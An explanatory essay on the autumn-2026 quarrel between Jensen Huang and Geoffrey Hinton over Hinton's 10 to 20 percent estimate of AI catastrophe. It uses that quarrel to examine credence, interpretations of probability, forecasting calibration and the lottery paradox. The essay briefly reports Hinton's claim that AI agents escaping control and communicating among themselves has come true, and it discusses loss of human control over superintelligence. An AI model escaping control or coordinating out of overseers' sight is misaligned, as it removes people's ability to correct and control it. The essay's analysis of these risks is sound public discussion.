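# What a 10 to 20 percent estimate of catastrophe commits its author to

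## What is the dispute over the 10 to 20 percent figure about?

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) estimate, as a percentage, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, by which they may mean the death of every human being, the collapse of civilisation, or the loss of human control over society. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer of September 2026, described as a best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe. There is no agreement on which event the term covers or by what date the event would happen. One of the best-known figures, 10 to 20 percent, comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's language models and won him a Nobel Prize in physics. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. His figure became the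 subject of a public quarrel in the autumn of 2026.

### Huang's charge and Hinton's reply

On 23 September 2026 the New York Times published an interview by Ezra Klein with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI laboratories depend on. When Klein asked about Hinton's figure, Huang said it was "not grounded on science" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*) and added, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong" (Constantin 2026, *We're creating alien beings*). His example of a failed prediction was Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans (Dina 2026, *Don't ship the product*). Huang also thought the forecasts were harmful, since they might scare young people away from college by convincing them that AI will take the jobs they would study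 for.

Huang and Hinton are closer on containment than the tone of their exchange suggests. Huang told Klein that laboratories should be shut down if they cannot contain their experiments, and he supported outside safety auditors. In October, Hinton joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter that, as Constantin reported, calls for a global organisation to set rules for containing AI models with hacking abilities and keep a record of failures.

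Hinton's reply appeared in the Guardian on 13 October. According to Constantin, he told the paper that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He added that a person who hears that a bus has a 10 percent chance of crashing does not get on it. Whatever the comparison shows about AI, Hinton wanted his number heard as a warning, and a warning can be sound even if the harm never happens.

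He had never offered the number as a measurement. On 12 August, six weeks before the Klein interview came out, he appeared on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026), where he said, in words that Axios later quoted: "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess." Such people, he said, are giving their gut feeling. The phrase was not new either. In 2025, when he told CBS News that he agreed with Elon Musk's 10 to 20 percent, he also called it a wild guess, and in Fortune's report of that interview the bounds he gave with more confidence were very wide: more than 1 percent and less than 99. (The event in that interview was AI taking control from people; both the event and the period have shifted since.)

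### Who else gives such figures

By the time Huang spoke, a similar number had already caused a small panic. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that in early September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned with a public post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him. The team works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the probability of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control.

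Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Axios found that many people took Hubinger's statement for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, a few weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Neither explanation settles whether the estimate is sound, since an accurate and sincere estimate could still be a blunder or help sales. Axios attributed the shock instead to the "probabilistic dialect" of AI researchers, who can use 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside the laboratories heard it as they would a 10 percent risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, which hardly anyone would accept.

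Hinton sided with the Anthropic researchers that week. He told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10 percent is a not unreasonable estimate, that nobody knows how to make a proper one, and that it is silly to say 1 percent, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has put the risk as high as 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". These figures are middling for the field. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, like Hinton a pioneer of neural networks, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. LeCun agrees with Hinton that any such number is a wild guess.

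### The terms

Much of the dispute comes from ideas that everyday speech doesn't distinguish. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, given as a number from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Suppose a friend tosses a coin, covers it with a cup, and peeks. The coin has already landed heads or tails, but someone who has not looked should still have a credence of 0.5 in heads, while the friend has a credence of 1 or 0. Both are reasonable, because a credence depends on what its holder knows.

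Hinton's figure looks like a credence in this sense. In a 2025 interview (transcript in The Singju Post), the podcaster Steven Bartlett asked him to bet between two friends, LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky. LeCun expects people to stay in control of the machines they build, while Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is confident that such machines would wipe humanity out. "I simply don't know," Hinton said. He said that if he had to bet, he would put the probability somewhere in between, and that his usual 10 to 20 percent was "just gut".

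Odds express the same belief as a ratio, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p / (1 − p). Rolling a six on a fair die has a probability of one in six, or odds of 1 to 5. That is about 17 percent, which falls inside Hinton's range. The ends of the range are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 4. Journalists mostly write "odds" when they mean probability, which is harmless as long as a percentage follows.

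The complement of an event is its not happening, and its probability is 100 percent minus the probability of the event. A commuter who sees a 15 percent chance of a late train therefore also sees an 85 percent chance that it will not be late. By the same subtraction, Hinton gives 80 to 90 percent to the statement that AI will not wipe out humanity. That range covers every outcome short of extinction, including a disaster that kills half of all people.

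A flat prediction states that an event will or will not happen, with no probability attached, as in "the next throw of the die will not be a six". A probability forecast states how likely the event is by a given date, as in "the chance of a six on the next throw is one in six". If the die shows a six, the flat prediction was false, but the forecast was not, at least not in the same way, because it allowed for a six. People easily understand this difference in sport. Tom's Hardware ran its report on Hubinger under a line noting that his figure was slightly below the Jets' odds of reaching the 2026 American football playoffs. Nobody would think a bookmaker quoting those odds was predicting that the Jets will reach the playoffs.

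The horizon of an estimate, the period within which the event would have to happen, matters as much as the number. A 15 percent chance that a boiler breaks down this week is a reason to ring a plumber, but a 15 percent chance over the next twenty years would make the boiler unusually reliable. A longer horizon can raise the probability of an event but never lower it, since a breakdown this week is also a breakdown within twenty years. Hubinger gave a horizon of ten years. Constantin describes Hinton's 10 to 20 percent as covering "the coming decades", and Axios quoted Musk's figure with no horizon.

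Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 15 percent chance of rain on 200 different days, it should rain on about 30 of them. Rain on 80 would show that the forecaster's figures were too low, and rain on two would show that they were too high. This is the ordinary way to assess someone's track record with probabilities, and it requires many forecasts with known outcomes because a single day can't show either error.

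### Two readings of one sentence

Huang and Hinton disagree about one sentence, roughly "there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity".

Huang treats the figure as the latest in a series of predictions, and as the kind of statement that ought to have research behind it. On that reading, it makes sense to trust Hinton less if his earlier predictions failed, and to give little weight to a number without a method, however eminent its author. Huang's complaint that the figure is "not grounded on science" criticizes how Hinton arrived at it. His complaint that Hinton's predictions were "wrong" can apply only to the earlier ones, because the outcome of this one isn't known yet. The example he chose, the advice about radiologists, is by his account a flat prediction. He would need a further argument to count its failure against a probability forecast, and it is far from obvious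 that a track record can refute a figure of this kind at all.

Hinton treats the estimate as a report of his credence and as a reason for care. On that reading, he concedes nothing by calling it a wild guess. He does not know, he thinks nobody does, and he uses the number to show roughly how far he is from being sure of safety. Huang's objection that no science produced the figure then repeats what Hinton had said on CNN. The objection still applies to how readers may take the figure, because headlines tend to give the percentage and omit the "wild guess", and a reader who sees only a Nobel laureate and a number may well suppose that somebody calculated it.

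Hinton doesn't keep strictly to his own reading either. His bus comparison is persuasive because of the 10 percent figure, and most people who heard such a figure about a bus would assume that a mechanic had looked at the brakes. In the Guardian interview, he also recalled that people had recently scoffed at the idea of AI agents escaping control and communicating among themselves, and said that all of it had since come true. He was appealing to his past foresight, and Huang says he fails that test.

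The disagreement is only partly about AI. It is also about what a person does in saying "10 to 20 percent", which involves several questions that were mixed together in the exchange. One is whether someone who admits to guessing can give a probability worth stating for an event that has never happened. Another is what Hinton is predicting. If he must give 80 to 90 percent to humanity's not being wiped out, he may seem to predict survival, and so to expect the same outcome as Huang. If that is a mistake, we need to know what he does assert, what else he must believe to be consistent, and whether he is bound to act like the passenger who stays off the bus. There are also questions about whether Hubinger's estimate can be compared with Hinton's, since a figure for ten years and one for decades may not measure the same thing, and about what listeners take from the words and whether better wording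 would have spared Hinton the charge. The hardest question may be Huang's own, which is whether decades without a catastrophe would show that 10 to 20 percent was too high.

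## Can an event that has never happened have a probability worth stating?

AI has never wiped out humanity, so there are no past cases to count when estimating how likely it is. Huang's complaint that no science lies behind Hinton's figure would be decisive if every probability had to come from such a count, but philosophers have disagreed about that for more than a century. Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, suggested treating the main theories of probability as accounts of separate subjects. This is useful here because "15 percent", the middle of Hinton's range, means something different under each theory.

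### What "15 percent" asserts

Insurers and casinos mostly use probability in the sense that the mathematician Richard von Mises made precise in *Probability, Statistics and Truth*. He started from what he called a collective, a long and patternless sequence of observations such as throws of a die. If a result A, such as a six, turns up n_A times in n throws, its probability P(A) is the limit that n_A / n approaches as n grows without end.

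A probability of this kind belongs to the whole sequence, not to any one member of it. An insurer can state how often men of 40 die within the year, but von Mises held that "probability of death" means nothing when applied to a single man. The man belongs to many groups (people over 40, men over 40, male smokers over 40), each with its own death rate, and narrowing the group leads towards a group of one, which has no rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

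Hinton's figure could be a frequency only if there were a long run of worlds that develop AI, and AI wiped out 15 percent of them. We have one world, and its outcome isn't known yet. A strict follower of von Mises would therefore call the figure meaningless rather than too high. They would say the same of an estimate of 0.1 percent, so the frequency theory doesn't support the view that the risk is tiny.

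Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, instead measured belief by people's choices. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if it rains tomorrow. Someone who regards 15 cents as the fair price, whether buying or selling, has a credence of 0.15 in rain. This number describes the person's belief and doesn't depend on repeated trials. The theory requires only that the person's prices be consistent with one another.

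Betting odds are an awkward way to measure belief in human extinction, since nobody could collect on the bet. But Ramsey already distrusted money as a measure and preferred to work from a person's preferences between options, and that method still works. Hinton could be offered a choice between cancelling the danger from AI and cancelling a draw of one ball from an urn of 100, where a black ball would bring about exactly the disaster that AI might. With two black balls in the urn, he would presumably cancel the danger from AI, and with fifty he would cancel the draw. If he is indifferent when there are fifteen, his credence that AI will cause the disaster is 0.15. The severity of the disaster doesn't affect the comparison because it is the same on both sides.

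A credence measured this way is definite, but it can still be baseless. Someone who settles on fifteen black balls after ten years of study has the same credence as someone who settles on fifteen after ten seconds, and neither violates the theory.

John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap, as the philosopher Isaac Levi describes them in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, thought that the available evidence should determine a person's credence. They took probability to be a logical relation, the degree to which evidence e supports a hypothesis h. Carnap tried to calculate this degree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* works through a small example. There are three objects, each of which either has some property or lacks it. Carnap gives a weight of 1/4 to each possible number of objects with the property (0, 1, 2 or 3) and divides that weight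 equally among the arrangements that produce the number. Before any observation, the third object has the property with probability 1/2. Suppose the first object is then found to have it. The arrangements in which the first object has the property have a total weight of 1/2, and those in which the first and third both have it have a total weight of 1/3. By logic alone, then, the observation raises the probability for the third object to (1/3) / (1/2), or 2/3.

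On this theory, someone who says "15 percent" is claiming that what we know supports an AI catastrophe to degree 0.15. This is a claim about the evidence, so it can be wrong even if the person sincerely believes it. But nobody can carry out Carnap's calculation for a real question, because the answer depends on how one describes the possibilities and weights them at the start.

An older rule from Laplace shows how much the estimate depends on such choices. After N successes in a row, it puts the probability of another success at (N + 1) / (N + 2) and of a failure at 1 / (N + 2). If every past technology that did not wipe out humanity counts as a success, someone who thinks only five were powerful enough to be comparable gets a 1/7 chance of failure, or about 14 percent, which is within Hinton's range. Someone who counts 998 inventions gets 0.1 percent. The rule doesn't specify which technologies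 to count. Hájek (2023) points out in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that the reference class problem has a counterpart in Carnap's theory, where one has to decide which evidence is relevant.

The science Huang demands behind the figure is this kind of support, and a person can sincerely hold a credence of 0.15 without it.

### What the range adds

Hinton gives two numbers, and there are several things he might mean by them.

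Hinton might have no single credence. Some philosophers represent a person's belief by a set of probabilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. Hinton's committee would have members at every point from 10 to 20 percent, and each would revise separately when news arrives. Suppose the news is three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each member's odds of catastrophe then triple. The member at 10 percent starts with odds of 1 to 9 and ends with 3 to 9, which is 25 percent. The member at 20 percent starts with 1 to 4 and ends with 3 to 4, which is about 43 percent. The news has therefore widened the committee's range from 10 points to about 18.

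Anna Mahtani lists Keynes, Levi and the philosopher James Joyce among those who have represented credences by ranges. Levi insisted that a range need not reflect confused thinking. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* reproduces, he wrote that declining to name one number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one. Joyce also holds that unspecific evidence calls for an unspecific credence.

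Or Hinton might have a single credence that he can't see clearly, and give a range for it as people do when they say a walk takes ten to twenty minutes. The statistician I. J. Good is often read this way. He pictured a black box that holds exact probabilities but gives its owner only rough comparisons, such as "this is more likely than that". Patient questioning with the urn should narrow the range if Good's picture is right, but will at some point stop helping if Levi is right that there is no hidden number to find.

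A range can also express doubt about where further thought would lead. Someone might expect a month of reading to leave their estimate anywhere between 10 and 20 percent. Their credence today should be about the average of the estimates they might reach, because if they expected to end up higher on average, they would have reason to raise it now. For a decision that can't wait, their credence is about 15 percent.

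Hinton's own remarks favour reading "10 to 20 percent" as a blurry single credence. In 2025 he gave wider bounds, 1 and 99 percent, with more confidence. If he had meant his range to include every opinion the evidence allows, it would be 1 to 99 percent, and "10 to 20 percent" is roughly his gut feeling within that range.

### The same bet, different research

Keynes distinguished which way the evidence leans from how much of it there is, and called the amount its weight. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin imagined three tennis matches, an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. You know the players in match A well, and they are evenly matched. You have never heard of either player in match B. You have heard that one player in match C is much better than the other, but not which one. In all three matches, 50 percent is a natural probability that the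 player who serves first will win. But one phone call could tell you who the better player in match C is and move your estimate far from 50 percent, while learning more about match A would probably leave it about the same.

The same holds at 15 percent. Suppose one hospital has recorded 1,500 deaths in 10,000 operations of some kind, and another has recorded 3 deaths in 20. A patient with nothing else to go on would put the risk at 15 percent in both. Ten more operations at each hospital without a death would lower the first hospital's rate to 14.99 percent and the second's to 10 percent. A patient who must decide today should make the same decision with either figure, but one who can wait has much more to gain from watching the second hospital.

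A guess about AI is more like the second hospital, or worse. Suppose someone's 15 percent comes from an even split between two theories. In one, advanced AI is easy to control and the risk is nil; in the other, control is hard and the risk is 30 percent. Research that showed which theory is true would move the estimate to 0 or 30 percent, whereas the first hospital's records hold no comparable discovery. Huang presents the weak evidence behind Hinton's figure as a reason to disregard it, but it is also a reason to pay for research. Research funders therefore need to see how uncertain an estimate is. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warned readers not to rely on that headline figure because the uncertainty behind it covered several orders of magnitude.

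It is harder to say whether thin evidence should also change the bet. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where the probabilities are measurable, and uncertainty, where they are not. Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg devised a test of how people respond to the difference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". They are avoiding unknown odds in both cases. But the first preference makes sense only if red is more probable than blue, and the second only if blue is more probable than red, so no single set of probabilities fits both.

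Those who think every rational person has precise credences consider it an error to dislike unknown odds. If it is not an error, a measured 15 percent and a guessed 15 percent may call for different bets, and when the risk is a catastrophe, that dislike will usually favour caution. A person who judges each option by the most pessimistic probability in the range will treat 10 to 20 percent as 20 percent when deciding whether to run the risk.

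### The case against using the number

None of this shows that governments should take such figures into account. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor gave the fullest argument against doing so in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They largely accept that unique events can have probabilities. Their objection is empirical and concerns only public policy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, so a forecaster whose number supports the restriction must be able to justify that number. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster could do this only by pointing to past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement.

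How well past cases can support a probability is a matter of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that car insurers might get answers that differ by 20 percent depending on which drivers they compare, a difference they can tolerate. Political forecasters have less guidance on which past cases to use. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made forecasting tournaments famous, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

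A good theory can make up for missing cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate how often large ones happen from how frequency falls as energy rises. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how much energy an impact would need to cause a global disaster. Nothing similar exists for AI. The nearest attempts estimate how much computation a human-level system would need by comparison with the brain, and even a perfect estimate would leave open whether people could control the system.

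That leaves the forecaster's record, which Narayanan and Kapoor examine with a thought experiment. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One reports it faithfully, while the other never goes below 1 percent and so overstates every smaller risk, some of them enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster is better using the logarithmic score, a standard formula for grading forecasts, and about a trillion using another, the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating very small risks is undetectable.

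This overstates the difficulty. Averaging over all forecasts hides the evidence, but one can look separately at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1 percent. At least one of 300 such events would occur with 95 percent probability if their true probability was 1 percent, but almost certainly none would if it was one in a million. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own approximation, the number of forecasts needed with the logarithmic score is also inversely proportional to the fourth power of the lowest probability the forecaster gives. A tournament could therefore expose somebody who never went below 15 percent, even for events that hardly ever happen, after about 2,000 forecasts.

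Their other point about records is much harder to answer. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, we would not take the prediction seriously. Skill at one kind of question is weak evidence of skill at a very different kind, and human extinction caused by AI is very different from anything anyone has a forecasting record on.

The essay also gives reasons to suspect that the estimates run high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and among those who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can signal commitment. These suspicions are plausible, but they would be more convincing if the essay gave as much attention to pressures in the other direction, which it mentions only in a note. A company's engineers, for example, have obvious reasons to think their product is safe.

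Blunter versions of this objection appeared in autumn 2026. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk argued that forecasts of tomorrow's rain rest on physics and centuries of data, and the odds of dying in a plane crash on a hundred years of aviation records, whereas Hubinger's 10 percent rests on his reputation. (Shendruk also changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "by 2030", a far more alarming forecast.) On this account, averaging many experts' hunches does not help, because it only combines many baseless numbers into one. That is right about errors the experts share. Errors that differ from person to person tend to cancel, but nobody knows which kind predominates here.

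In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) is more interested in what the number is for than in whether it means anything. Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define an event, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that this method is not wholly satisfactory when the event is the death of everyone. Even an accurate forecast can address the wrong question. Harford retells a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully projected world demand for computing power but never asked whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops. A government might likewise learn nothing from an exchange of p(doom) figures about what could go wrong or how to stop it.

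### What the forecasting record supports

Shendruk's contrast leaves out a large middle ground. Elections, wars and resignations don't repeat as rainy days do, and no physics governs them, but some people forecast them well. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten, defends such forecasts with the example of a team of top forecasters that gives a president a 17 percent chance of impeachment. The event is unique, but the number isn't arbitrary, because the team is well calibrated, other good forecasters arrive at something close to its number, and an oil trader who relied on the team's numbers would make more money than one who picked numbers at random. If somebody insists that such a number still isn't a probability, Alexander is content to call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

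He also denies that stating a number implies more knowledge than the speaker has. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both get 50 percent, because a probability expresses the balance of the evidence, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask. This is Keynes's distinction again, and it answers the complaint that percentages are falsely precise. "Fairly unlikely" rests on the same evidence as "15 percent" and is harder to compare with anyone else's view.

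Alexander is less convincing when he moves on to AI. He gives 17 percent for impeachment, 66 percent for people landing on Mars before 2050 and 20 percent for AI destroying all humans before 2100, and asks readers to treat all three alike. But the 17 percent rested on a record of similar questions with known answers, which the 20 percent lacks. He concedes that people hold AI probabilities more lightly. He also claims that someone with no knowledge at all should say 50 percent. An old objection is that the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. Extinction gets a half if the options are "AI destroys us" and "it does not", but a third if they are extinction, subjugation and neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a neater case, a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a side is under half a foot is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on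 whether one treats all lengths, all face areas or all volumes as equally likely.

The forecasting record is solid. From 2011 the American intelligence community's research agency ran tournaments in which thousands of people forecast political and economic events. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that the organisers named the top 2 percent each year "superforecasters", who then beat intelligence analysts on the same questions by roughly 30 percent on the Brier score. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the winning programme scored 25 to 70 percent better than its competitors on more than 400 questions over four years.

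The most direct evidence on Hinton's figure would be how often events happen when good forecasters give them between 10 and 20 percent. Overall scores don't show this, because they average over all probabilities and reward boldness as well as calibration. Alexander asserts that good forecasters are calibrated, and cites a finding that rounding their estimates, say from 23 percent to 20, makes them less accurate, but he gives no counts for low probabilities. A useful test would need many forecasts in that range. If 400 questions were spread evenly between 10 and 90 percent, about 50 would fall in Hinton's range. If the forecasters were perfectly calibrated, we would expect 7 or 8 of those events to happen, but luck alone could easily make it 3 or 12. A tournament of that size can show that a forecaster's "15 percent" does not mean 40, but it can't reliably distinguish 15 from 10.

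It is unclear how much of this skill would carry over to forecasting AI catastrophe. To test whether it extends beyond forecasting, Mellers and colleagues gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates laboratory tasks, such as working out the chance of breast cancer after a positive scan. The superforecasters did as well as the others or better, so they probably reason consistently and use evidence well on any question. But the same paper notes that experts predict better when they get regular, clear feedback and repeated chances to learn. Meteorologists, bridge players and racetrack bookmakers, its examples of well-calibrated professionals, get such feedback, but people forecasting human extinction do not.

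The tournament record therefore shows that some one-off events can have useful probabilities, but it provides very little direct support for Hinton's estimate. Hinton is not a superforecaster, and sound forecasting habits don't help much when there is so little evidence to apply them to.

Forecasting smaller disasters is one way to narrow the gap. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of roughly a billion deaths at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. Outcomes will show whether the forecasters are good at predicting the smallest of these losses, but extending that judgment to a billion deaths is itself a guess.

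### Taleb against Tetlock

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks skill at forecasting tournaments is the wrong skill for forecasting catastrophes. In 2022 he and two co-authors called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade". Tetlock and his colleagues replied that they had never set out to measure extreme risks. Their sponsors wanted better answers to questions that would soon be settled, and deliberately chose events that experts gave a probability between 10 and 90 percent. Tetlock and his colleagues expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, and say nobody knows how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping.

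Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered with mathematics. Let X be the size of a disaster, say the number of deaths, and K a threshold. A forecaster estimates P(X > K), the chance of exceeding the threshold. A planner cares about the expected loss from all the disasters beyond it, which is

K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards.

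The first term treats every disaster beyond the threshold as if it were exactly K in size, and the integral adds the excess. For many natural and social disasters, the chance of exceeding x falls off roughly as x to the power −α. The whole sum is then α / (α − 1) times the first term, as long as α is greater than 1. The expected loss is twice the first term when α is 2, eleven times the first term when α is 1.1, and infinite when α is 1 or below. Taleb and colleagues put α below 1 for wars and pandemics. If they are right, an excellent forecast of whether a war will kill more than a thousand people would still leave a planner with almost no idea how many deaths to expect.

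This argument weakens some AI estimates more than others. It applies fully if "catastrophe" means any disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, because the figure then combines outcomes of very different size. It applies much less to an estimate of extinction, because deaths can't exceed the number of people alive and the integral beyond the threshold is therefore zero.

Taleb and colleagues also ask what anyone would do differently on hearing that the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea was 17 percent instead of 15. The answer is probably nothing. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen a more favourable example, in which an American president in late 2019 raises the estimated probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 percent to 10. The dispute about AI is more like the pandemic example, because a great many policies depend on whether Hinton should have said 15 percent or 0.1, though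 few depend on whether he should have said 15 or 17.

Tetlock's side has a further argument that Taleb's reply never really answers. Taleb wants precaution against systemic risks but admits that some claims of risk are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues say that to dismiss those claims, he must judge some disasters too improbable to bother with. Otherwise anyone with a frightening story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Better forecasting would at least let him sort the claims with fewer false alarms. In their illustration, which uses made-up but realistic curves, a superforecaster who wants to catch 84 percent of real threats must accept false alarms for half of the harmless ones, and an ordinary forecaster must accept them for two thirds.

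### Deciding without a number

The same argument applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay asks why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Their answer, in effect, is that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof, which is a respectable political principle but doesn't reduce the risk.

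Their own essay relies on probabilities too. They argue that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, which compares the chance of disaster under two policies. They also mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15 percent, and remark that this is about a thousand times too high for the label. That implies a limit for techno-optimism of around 0.015 percent. In setting it, they made a judgement on the scale that they want policymakers to ignore, though they didn't disclose a p(doom) of their own.

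People who weigh cost against expected loss but refuse to give a probability still act on an implicit bound, rather than the implicit number often attributed to them. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 billion dollars and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that a government values at 10 trillion. The measure is worth buying if the risk is above 0.1 percent. A government that accepts those values and turns the measure down is acting as though the risk were lower than that. If it buys the measure, it is acting as though the risk were higher, but it could have 1 percent or 50 percent in mind. Someone guided by the burden of proof or by the worst case doesn't weigh costs this way, so their decision doesn't imply even a bound.

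A bound is also much easier to defend than an estimate. To support that measure, Hinton would only need to show that the risk is at least one in a thousand, not that it is 10 to 20 percent. A critic who opposed the measure because of its cost would have to argue that the risk is below one in a thousand.

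## Does a 10 to 20 percent estimate predict that the catastrophe will not happen?

A critic could argue that Hinton, despite his warnings, predicts that AI will not wipe out humanity. If he gives the catastrophe a 15 percent chance, he gives its absence 85 percent, so he thinks its absence is more likely. The critic would add that thinking an outcome more likely means predicting it. On this argument, if AI does wipe out humanity, Hinton's prediction will have been wrong, along with those of the optimists.

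The arithmetic is right, and Hinton can't consistently deny that he thinks survival is more likely. But the last step of the argument is weak, because a person can think an outcome is more likely without believing that it will happen, and can believe that it will happen without telling anyone so.

### When does 85 percent amount to belief?

The simplest link between credence and belief is the Lockean thesis, which holds that believing a statement means having a credence in it above some threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* also mentions a less demanding proposal, that people should believe whatever they find more likely than its negation. On that proposal, Hinton should believe that humanity will survive. Most Lockeans set the threshold higher than 0.5, though they disagree on how high, so the same opinion of AI may or may not count as a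 belief in survival. With a threshold of 0.75, Hinton believes in survival whichever number in his range he means. With a threshold of 0.95, he doesn't. With a threshold of 0.85, he does if he means 10 percent but not if he means 20.

In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg showed that any threshold short of certainty, however high, leads to a problem. *A Review of the Lottery Paradox* gives his example with a threshold of 0.99. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Ticket 1 will lose with probability 0.999, so a Lockean believes that it will lose, and likewise for every other ticket. Anyone who believes all these statements seems committed to believing that no ticket will win, yet they know that one will. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a lottery with 100,000 tickets.

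Igor Douven's collection *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief* describes a conflict between the Lockean thesis and two principles that seem just as hard to deny: that it is rational to combine two rational beliefs into one, and that it is never rational to believe a contradiction. At least one of the three has to be given up, and Kyburg rejected the principle about combining beliefs.

At 85 percent, the same problem arises with far fewer than a thousand tickets. For example, a minister responsible for ten dams might give each a 15 percent chance of failing within the decade and treat the failures as independent. If the minister believes whatever has a probability above 0.8, he believes of each dam that it will hold. But the probability that all ten hold is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20 percent. He therefore gives slightly over 80 percent to at least one failure, and believes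 that a dam will fail. These eleven beliefs cannot all be true, although the probabilities behind them are consistent. Applied to each dam, the critic's argument would turn the minister's ten warnings into ten predictions of safety, even though he is fairly confident that at least one dam will fail.

### Best guesses

Other philosophers think that ordinary belief takes much less confidence than a high threshold implies. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) argued in *Belief is weak* that a person needs less evidence to believe something than to assert it. Everyday speech supports their view, since "I think it will rain, but I'm not sure" is an ordinary remark.

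Holguín (2022) goes further in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, arguing that to think something is true is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand, and that a sensible guess can be very improbable. Suppose one person holds 48 of the 100 tickets in a lottery and 52 other people hold one each. If someone asks who you think will win, it is reasonable to name the person with 48 tickets, even though that person will probably lose. The same is true if the leading player has 10 of 1,000 tickets and everyone else has one.

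Whether it is reasonable to think an outcome will happen depends on how its probability compares with that of each alternative, so no fixed threshold can explain it. A gambler who gives three horses 40, 35 and 25 percent can reasonably think that the first will win. If the gambler instead gave them 45, 50 and 5 percent, it would be unreasonable to think so, even though the first horse's probability would be higher.

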